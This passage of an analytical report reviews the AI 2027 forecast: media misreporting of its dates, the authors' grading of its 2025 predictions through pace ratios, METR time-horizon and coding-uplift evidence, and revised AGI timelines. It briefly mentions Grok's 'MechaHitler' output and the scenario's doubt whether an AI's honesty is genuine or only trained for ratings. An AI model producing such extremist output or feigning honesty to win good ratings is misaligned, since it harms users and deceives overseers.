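Reporters could have avoided some of these mistakes by reading the scenario's front page. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note there "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians had been somewhat later. The note had been up for about six weeks when the Guardian's story appeared. The model's website also had an explanation in the top left corner that the displayed dates used Lifland's settings.

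The team still accepted part of the blame. It called the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also changed the model's website to open with Kokotajlo's settings. This removes one source of confusion, since most of the coverage is about him, but visitors who see his settings first may take them for the team's view.

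In a comment under the AI Futures Project's post, one of the authors said that the team had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied any error in its article. A reader advised writing directly to the reporters and their editors. Another thought the team should use a fixed vocabulary for probabilities, as intelligence analysts sometimes do. That might help with overconfidence, but it would not prevent reporters from subtracting a mode from a median.

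The journalists weren't unusually careless. The team acknowledged that others had also had trouble following how its views had changed. News reporters could hardly be expected to preserve a distinction that Lifland, one of the forecasters, has himself treated lightly. When he explained on AXRP in August 2026 that the scenario's timeline was what the authors thought most likely, he added that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

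The title made this reading more likely. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that AI 2027 was a scenario forecast and one of many possibilities, but the name contains a year and the second sentence on the front page calls the story a "best guess". Douthat introduced the forecast in *The New York Times* in May 2025 as suggesting that some kind of machine god may be with us by 2027. His "may" is fair, but the only date listeners heard was 2027. One critic wrote that the scenario predicted a major turning point around 2027 "per its title". The team worried that later dates would look like a retreat, and one member thought about renaming the scenario. He disliked the idea because it seemed an expensive way to repeat what the team had said from the start, though he didn't rule it out.

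Reporters and the authors share the blame for these errors. The authors had denied being confident of 2027 often enough that reporters should have known better, and nobody on the team had given a date for extinction that could be revised. The authors are more responsible for the confusion between the mode and the median. AI 2027 put the mode in its title and the medians in a footnote, and the authors did not explain the difference on the front page until seven months later.

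### Whether policy had relied on the early date

Marcus also claimed that the United States had built its "entire national policy" on AI around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. He argued that the White House took its cues from popular podcasts, which had welcomed AI 2027 and refused to let him answer it. He thought the scenario also helped companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by making AGI seem imminent.

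His evidence is that the vice-president had mentioned the scenario and that some of its talking points resembled Washington's. He doesn't name a decision that officials would have made differently if the year in the title had been 2030. When an interviewer asked JD Vance in May 2025 whether the government might pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes this answer as proof that the scenario hadn't made him take a pause seriously. Vance's worry about China would apply just as well to AGI in 2031. It also discourages the kind of policy the authors want. In July 2026 Larsen presented a plan to Axios' *First look* (2026) that calls for an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

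Others had relied more heavily on the 2027 date. Aschenbrenner combined "AGI by 2027" with sweeping demands on national security while raising an investment fund on the same thesis. A Lawfare article on his essay argued that claims with such high stakes and financial incentives needed intense scrutiny. Anthropic had also given the government an early date, and Redwood Research noted that some of the company's statements sounded as if it put the probability above 50%. Officials who planned around 2027 could have got the date from any of these sources, and Anthropic's wording was in places more confident than Kokotajlo's.

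Krishnan still had some reason to be annoyed. On a fair comparison, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by only about two years, from 2028 in April 2025 to 2030 by November. But those two years matter to an official in this administration because they move the median from Trump's term into the next president's.

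## February 2026: scoring the scenario's predictions for 2025

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027 with what had happened by the end of 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they concluded that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace and that most of its descriptive claims were on schedule.

The scoring was also meant to be a forecasting method. A forecaster writes a detailed story, later measures how fast events are moving compared with it, and adjusts the remaining dates. The method doesn't require an estimate of how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, but it assumes the story has the right events in the right order.

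### From a prediction to a pace ratio

The pace ratio is a quantity's actual progress divided by the progress the scenario predicted over the same period. One such quantity is the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests AIs on fixing real problems in public software projects. The team put that score at 72% when the story begins, and AI 2027 predicts 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 percentage points. The best actual score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 points. A straight-line calculation gives a pace ratio of 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.19.

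That figure depends on which scores count and which date is used. Claude Sonnet 4 had already scored 80.2% when it could make several attempts in parallel, and counting that score would give a ratio of 0.63. By the end of 2025 the best score was 81%, a gain of nine points in nine months. If the scenario gains its 13 points steadily over four months, it gains the first nine in 2.8 months, so the ratio is 0.31.

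Counting doublings makes more sense for a quantity that doubles regularly, such as a time horizon. If the scenario has four doublings in a period and three occur, the ratio of actual to predicted doublings is 0.75, although the final value is only half the predicted one.

The 15 individual predictions had a mean ratio of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so these averages reflect data centres more than what AIs can do. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across categories, which gave aggregates of 58% to 66%.

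They had a good reason for this choice. Most of their uncertainty about dates concerns how capable AI will be for a given amount of computing power, and they can track capabilities directly. But a category with only one or two predictions counts as much as the seven about computing power, so one doubtful estimate can change the total a lot. Still, a different average would have made their scenario look better.

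*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* regraded the scenario in August 2026 and concluded that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of its pace. Kokotajlo used about 75% in his own forecast. The regrade drops the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it scores AI's help with research separately for public and internal systems. Removing a prediction as far behind as the one for SWE-bench raises the average by itself, so the change from 65% to 75% doesn't cleanly measure how much AI progress sped up between the two gradings.

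### Benchmarks and time horizons

AI 2027 was clearly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but so were other forecasters. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% by the end of the year, seven points too high.

The other benchmark prediction for mid-2025, 65% on OSWorld, did better. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 came true in September, late "by weeks, not months". Its author used OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, and argued that the two versions were interchangeable. The highest score came from a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5 that made ten attempts and chose among them. "Weeks" is fair for OSWorld but not for SWE-bench, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

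Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on the version of the schedule. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation from the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the scenario's website, which the authors had by then admitted was wrong. Both figures account for METR's later revision of its tasks. The authors say a path from their December 2025 model would have given a ratio between the two.

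The team was right to prefer the first comparison, but readers saw the faulty curve in April, and the team plotted the better one only after publication. The result is either 4% fast or 34% slow depending on which curve is used, so this isn't a very demanding test of the forecast.

The paths for 2026 differ even more. On AI 2027's schedule, the April model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the December model reaches about a year, which is roughly 17 times as long, or four extra doublings. One reader asked which of the two was the prediction. Both are attempts to attach time horizons to the same story, so a horizon of two working months would be ahead of the April model's path but far behind the December model's.

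### Useful but unreliable agents

AI 2027 also describes what AI agents would be like in 2025 and how the companies that make them would compete. The authors graded these passages in words.

| The scenario's claim about 2025 | What happened | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies advertise agents as personal assistants for errands, but few people use them | OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July with a demonstration of it booking a trip, and it struggled to win users | Seems correct |
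| Coding agents work more like employees, take instructions through Slack or Teams and sometimes save days of work | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $500 million a year by September, but people didn't make especially heavy use of Slack or Teams | Fairly accurate |
| Agents are impressive in chosen examples and unreliable in practice, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month | Coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected | Broadly accurate |
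| The leading company's new model is great at helping with AI research | AIs helped a lot with coding and less with other parts of research | No clear verdict |
| Rivals are 3 to 9 months behind the leader | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart | Closer than predicted |
| Chatbots cause no unprovoked incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it | Possible counterexample |

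Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) finds the same contrast between errands and coding. It reports that OpenAI's and Perplexity's web browsers with built-in agents struggled to gain users, and that a trial of OpenAI's Instant Checkout at Walmart was disappointing. Walmart did better with Sparky, a chatbot inside its own app. About half of the app's users have tried it, and their average orders are 35% larger than other customers'. The larger orders may reflect keen shoppers being more likely to try a chatbot, but the wide use suggests that people accept AI help more readily in an app they already know.

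Some of the scenario's claims were easy to get right. OpenAI had already released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, when AI 2027 was published, and the scenario mentions it by name. The authors also concede that their account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true at the time.

The scenario describes agents that bungle errands while programmers come to depend on them. That was still more than a safe guess, and it was a good forecast compared with some others. One prediction that Taylor collected was that Manus, an agent from a Chinese start-up, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. Another forecaster expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%.

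### Coding uplift and METR's trial

The most serious miss was on how much AI speeds up AI research. AI 2027 has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February the team scored progress on this speed-up at only 17% of the scenario's pace, largely because it had revised its estimate of the starting point.

METR had run a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools with experienced open-source developers. For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The trial included 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to the AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help assess AI predictions. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, coding uplift is 100 ÷ 119, or 0.84.

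The trial had only sixteen participants, and it doesn't show that AI slowed down engineers at AI companies, who may work on different kinds of code and have better tools. But it directly measured an effect that forecasters had mostly judged from what programmers told them. It came out in July 2025, three months after the scenario. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's post, one of the authors explained that, without that result, they had assumed more speed-up in early 2025 than there was. They estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had assumed for the start of the story.

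An invented example shows how this affects the ratio. Suppose the forecasters believed the speed-up was 1.25 in April and predicted 1.55 by December. They later decide that it was 1.00 in April and 1.30 in December. The speed-up then rose by 0.30, exactly as they predicted. But measured from the original starting point of 1.25, it rose by only 0.05, which is 17% of the predicted rise.

The author thought the grade was "arguably" too harsh for this reason. It understates how fast AI's help was growing, but the low level still matters because the scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up research by early 2027. A ratio of 17% over nine months means reality was about seven and a half months behind. If the growth really was on schedule, that delay would stay about the same, but extrapolating from the ratio makes it longer every month. The authors acknowledged in August that it was not very natural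 to describe this error as a slower pace.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that METR's later follow-up found a coding uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them a lot were less likely to join a study that might make them work without it. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The participants in the two studies weren't comparable, so the rise from 0.84 in the earlier study doesn't reliably show that AI tools had become 24% to 43% more helpful.

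Surveys gave much higher figures. The median answer among Anthropic's technical staff was a coding uplift of 2. Even if that figure was right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, since faster coding doesn't supply more computing power for experiments. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post was surprised that uplift had scored so badly when time horizons were on schedule, and suspected that the data were at fault. He noted that individual estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, ranged from a 30% speed-up to 700%. The author who replied agreed that the team badly needed better measurements.

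### Extending the ratio to takeoff

In the scenario, takeoff spans 2027, beginning 21 months after April 2025 and ending 33 months after it. At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would begin after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65), in late 2027, and end after about 51 months (33 ÷ 0.65), in mid-2029. Repeating the calculation with other ratios shows how much these dates depend on the choice of average.

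| Pace ratio | Where the ratio comes from | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest category aggregate, February 2026 | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February 2026 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean over individual predictions in February, and Kokotajlo's figure in August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median over individual predictions, February 2026 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

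The authors expected later dates than the headline ratio gives because they thought training compute and the number of human researchers, which have both been growing quickly, would grow more slowly in the next few years. To estimate the effect, they adjusted the AI Futures Model so that takeoff happened on the 65% schedule without this slowdown, then restored the slowdown. Takeoff moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

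The adjusted start was earlier than either man's median date for full automation of coding, but the two-year takeoff was longer than Kokotajlo expected. Neither man simply adopted the result. They warned that even at the end of 2026, it would probably be hard to predict with high confidence whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

The evidence from 2025 supports estimates of when takeoff will start better than estimates of how long it will last. Quantities such as benchmark scores show how fast AI was approaching the automation of coding in 2025. The length of takeoff depends on how much automated coders and researchers speed up their own improvement, which nobody could observe then. Dividing 12 months by 0.65 gives a takeoff of about 18 months, but this assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will slow that feedback loop by the same proportion.

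### How well the score stands up

The team's numerical scores don't look inflated, even though it had an incentive to grade its own forecast generously. It led with 65% when it could have led with 84%, and it penalized itself for a wrong starting estimate. Outsiders tended to be more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* counted the delay in weeks, and one reader who had reviewed the scenario in November 2025 said he would have put its pace at 75% to 80%. Observer's figure of about two-thirds of the expected pace comes from the team, so it isn't a second measurement.

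The verbal verdicts are easier to dispute. The authors wrote that biological weapons capabilities "seem on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into higher risk categories. A reader objected that Anthropic had done so as a precaution, saying only that it could not rule out the need for stronger protection. He also saw little evidence that AI could help a novice through laboratory work. Another reader noticed that, on the April graph, Agent-1, the scenario's model for late 2025, needs an 80% horizon of between a week and a month. No real model had come close to that, so he asked how the claims about Agent-1 could be mostly correct. Those claims are probably about what such a model is used for, which means a much weaker model can satisfy them and they are poor evidence about the pace of progress.

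A third reader pointed out that companies now release their best models within a month or two of having them, whereas AI 2027 had led him to expect companies to use them secretly for much longer. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to include this.

The score leaves out claims that nobody can grade. AI 2027 asks whether Agent-1's honesty is a firm commitment or only a habit that earns good ratings in training, and no existing technique can settle that. In August the team also left out the leading Chinese company's computing budget for lack of data. The percentage therefore covers only the measurable part of the story, which is mostly technical and commercial. The team's largest prediction error in the August regrade was on a social question, how prominent AI would become as a public issue. The survey it had chosen showed no change. The team doubted that the survey was a good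 measure but still reported the result.

Reviews of other forecasters help to show whether 65% is good or bad. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated overestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the opposite over 18 months. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says readers would have done well to assume that whatever those leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. The two reviews cover different people and periods. Taylor collected striking predictions about 2025, while Todd included most of 2026. At 65% of AI 2027's pace, something it predicts in six months takes a little over nine, so it looks ordinary beside Todd's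 company leaders.

The most serious objection is that test scores may reveal little about how soon AI can do real work. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But it notes that two people can agree about the scores and still disagree about the date, because one thinks the benchmarks mean less. It describes this disagreement, which no benchmark result could settle, as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a start-up whose founders expect full automation much later.

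The gap between AIs' performance on tests and at work also varies with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, the horizon is shorter than on METR's. METR's measured horizon could therefore match the scenario's path even if AIs did less of a company's research than the scenario describes.

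## April to August 2026: the forecasters move their dates earlier

Three months after releasing the new model, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates back towards 2027. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from early April, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for a TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and around mid-2033 for Lifland.

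Their main reasons concerned time horizons. In January METR had added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Older models' horizons came out shorter and recent models' longer, so the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This part of the faster trend came from the change in the test, not from better AI, and most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error.

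Newly measured models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then continued the fast trend. Both forecasters had estimated the current doubling time at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate to 4 months and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an AC needs, from three working years to one.

Even four months is slower than METR's 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But like Kokotajlo in December, it predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power, which it expects in 2026 or 2027.

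The forecasters also gave a little weight to the opinions of researchers at AI companies, some of whom kept predicting automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies had thought an AC possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

### How the new inputs changed Kokotajlo's date

Suppose the best AI had an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026. The table shows how long it would take to reach each of Kokotajlo's requirements if the doubling time stayed constant.

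| Horizon an AC needs | Doublings | Months at 5.5 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three working years (6,000 hours) | 12.0 | 66 | 48 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 10.4 | 57 | 42 |

Together the two changes shorten the forecast by 24 months, 18 of which come from the shorter doubling time alone. But 42 months from April 2026 is October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's new median. The remaining difference must come from the model's other assumptions, that doubling times may shrink and that AI increasingly speeds up AI research. If each doubling took only 10% less time than the last, the same 10.4 doublings would take 27 months and end in mid-2028. Kokotajlo's new median therefore still depended partly on the kind of curve that titotal had criticised the previous summer.

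Lifland tested the inputs in a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project site. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the model gave an AC in June 2028. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the date to October. Then also raising the required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years moved it to December 2029, one month later than with all of Lifland's own inputs. These two inputs explain nearly all the difference between their model dates. A 125-fold longer horizon takes seven more doublings, which would last 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each. The model added only 14 months because its later doublings are much shorter.

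Lifland thought Kokotajlo expected an AC to need less reliability and to face shorter tasks than Lifland himself expected, partly because they disagreed about how to count work that many people do in parallel. He described the largest remaining difference as one of "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents was leading to an AC in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland felt that it was slower.

### Time horizons outgrow METR's tasks

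METR's measurements became much less precise just as the forecasters were relying on them. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. At four months per doubling, going from the low end to the high end would take about 15 months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

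To find the length at which a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for that model. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so solving one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, which companies deliberately train their models to solve. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

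The 80% horizon, which the forecasters use for the AC, is shorter, but it can fall when a model gets better at very long tasks. This is because METR derives the 50% and 80% figures from a single curve with two parameters, as it explained in a January note (METR, 2026).

There is also little reason to assume that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AIs, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This doesn't explain the recent speed, though, because the recent growth started above that range. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the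 doubling time was less than 5 months. Fithian's result is more of a problem for forecasts that extend the trend from hours to years, where nobody has checked how difficulty grows with length.

In January, Witkin objected in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks were too unlike real work. A program scores all of them, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. He concluded that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong for coding, where many real tasks can also be checked automatically, but it is a fair objection to using the benchmark to forecast the AC, which must replace everything a company's engineers do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, reports that AIs' horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those METR measures. At 80% success, OpenAI's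 internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts.

METR released a broader set of results that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

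### Extrapolating uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters thought time horizons had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for predicting when an AC will arrive. They didn't know what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether doubling times would shrink. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* therefore adds two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one based on revenue.

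An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters subtract 1 to get the extra speed and extrapolate that. Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift was 2, an extra speed of 1. He expected the extra speed to double every five months and an AC to arrive at an uplift of 20, an extra speed of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one of these inputs at a time.

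| Inputs | Doublings | Date of an AC |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The uplift required for an AC matters much less than the required horizon did. Raising it from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the AC by less than four months. But the starting uplift now matters a great deal. The AC dates are two and a half years apart for starting values of 4, the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, and 1.04, the lowest estimate from METR's follow-up study.

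The growth rate is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys gave an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was more capable than expected from Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

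Those two survey figures are hard to compare because the first is a median among staff chosen for heavy use of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters argued that even if staff overestimate their uplift, the estimate of its growth rate holds unless that bias is increasing. But this depends on the kind of bias, because when uplift is close to 1, a small error in it causes a large error in the trend. If everyone overstated their speed by 20% in both surveys, true uplift rose from 1.04 to 3.3, and the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grew 56-fold, not 12-fold.

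A later experiment is consistent with rapid growth but doesn't establish the rate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 made them 2.7 times as fast, and the gain over working without AI more than tripled, from 50% to 170%. However, this was a pilot on a single task, and METR didn't measure how fast people worked without AI.

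The revenue method starts from Epoch AI's capability index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. The leading developer's annual revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The AI Futures Project expected revenue growth to slow and used a current rate of five to seven times a year, at which a tenfold increase takes 14 to 17 months. Forecasters must then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first gets an AC. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight.

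### The August forecasts

| Forecaster | April median for an AC | August median | August 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | No forecast | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Brendan Halstead, a researcher on the team who was giving his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He put the chance of an AC by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%. Lifland again set his date later than the model's, for the same reasons as in December. Kokotajlo made his forecast slightly more confident than the model's because he had reached similar dates with all three methods.

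He also checked those dates against the August regrading of AI 2027, which put the real pace at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier as a result.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all of them and the same model turned those inputs into dates. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift calculation before he set his own uplift inputs.

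The August dates are also for a slightly different scenario, in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and governments and companies don't deliberately slow it down. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming this, although the project's documentation implied otherwise. Some of the change since April could therefore come from clarifying the assumption.

Less than three months later, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

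### Forecasters whose dates did not move earlier

In April 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was 2031. By late July 2026 it was October 2032, and in early September a reader on the AI Futures Project site reported that it was February 2033. The date had moved later, but the expected wait had stayed at a little over six years. A separate Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" had a median of August 2028, which shows how much the forecast date depends on the definition.

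The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median AGI date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under its demanding definition, AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely, and would be later without that assumption.

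A TED-AI is nearly as demanding a milestone, and in April Kokotajlo's median for it was around mid-2029, so the difference in definitions can't explain the two-decade gap. The two sides must also disagree about how quickly automated coding would lead to everything else. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

### Responsiveness or noise

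Kokotajlo moved his median later through 2025 and then earlier twice in 2026. That alone isn't a sign of bad forecasting, because new evidence can support a later date and then an earlier one. He had said in December 2025 that he would move his date earlier if time horizons kept growing at their recent pace, and they did.

But in December he had also expected private information to move the date earlier within a few months. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability soon should usually raise it at once, so some of the April change probably came late. Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November, when many people had just shortened their timelines. He thought much of that shift was people correcting an earlier failure to update.

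Some of the movement is also within measurement error. A half-month change in the doubling time shifted Kokotajlo's model date by four months, and METR's figures for the newest models were far too imprecise to confirm a difference that small. The forecasters' AC medians were a little over two years apart in both December and August, so the new evidence hardly brought them closer together.

Lifland's view of the near future also changed less than the shift in his median suggests. The median moved about two years earlier between December and August, but in both forecasts he gave an AC about a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027.

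## Compute, spending and revenue against the scenario, 2025–2026

Most of AI 2027's figures for hardware and money come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by a co-author of the scenario. Dean measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2024. He expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's stock would grow about 2.25-fold. The leading company would use a rising share of that stock, and its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year. He based the company's revenue on OpenAI's, which was about $4 billion in 2024, and expected $14 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2026.

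The best record of what happened is the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October 2026, the prospectus that US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. An auditor must check the annual accounts in an S-1, but usually not the half-year ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. OpenAI has put off going public until 2027, so most of its recent figures come from unnamed sources, including those for Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

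Both companies often quote a run rate, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this is far more than it has earned over the past year. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), Anthropic ended 2025 with a run rate of $9 billion. That was about twice its revenue for the year.

The valuations come from investors. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation* covers OpenAI's private funding rounds, and The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) covers Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026. The hardware figures are outside estimates. Those for chips come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and those for sales of AI infrastructure come from S&P Global (2026).

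The pace ratios below are based on the number of doublings from OpenAI's starting figures. For revenue, these are a run rate of $6 billion at the end of 2024 and annual revenue of $4 billion for that year. The starting valuation is the $300 billion OpenAI was worth when AI 2027 came out, and the starting chip count is Dean's estimate that OpenAI used 460,000 in December 2024. Where AI 2027 has no figure for a date, the table uses a value based on steady growth between the two nearest figures.

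| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome | Kind of evidence | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company's run rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Authors' grading, AI Futures Project | 1.1 |
| The same, July 2026 | About $35 billion | $65 billion (Anthropic) | Unnamed sources, Reuters | 1.4 |
| The same, September 2026 | About $42 billion | About $50 billion (OpenAI) | Unnamed source, Reuters | 1.1 |
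| Leading company's revenue for all of 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion by September (Anthropic) | S-1 and company report, Financial Express and Bloomberg | 1.0 if the fourth quarter matches the third |
| Leading company's valuation, spring 2026 | $1 trillion | $852 billion (OpenAI, March) | Funding round, Asianet Newsable | 0.9 |
| The same, November 2026 | About $2.2 trillion | $1.3 to $1.8 trillion (Anthropic) | Share price, The Paypers | 0.7 to 0.9 |
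| Leading company's chips, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 1 to 3 million (OpenAI) | Inferred from estimates by Epoch AI | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Leading company's power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | About 0.8 to 2.3 GW (OpenAI) | Inferred from the chips | Not a separate test |
| World spending on AI data centres, 2025 | $400 billion | $337 billion | Market estimate, S&P Global | 0.6, on a different definition |
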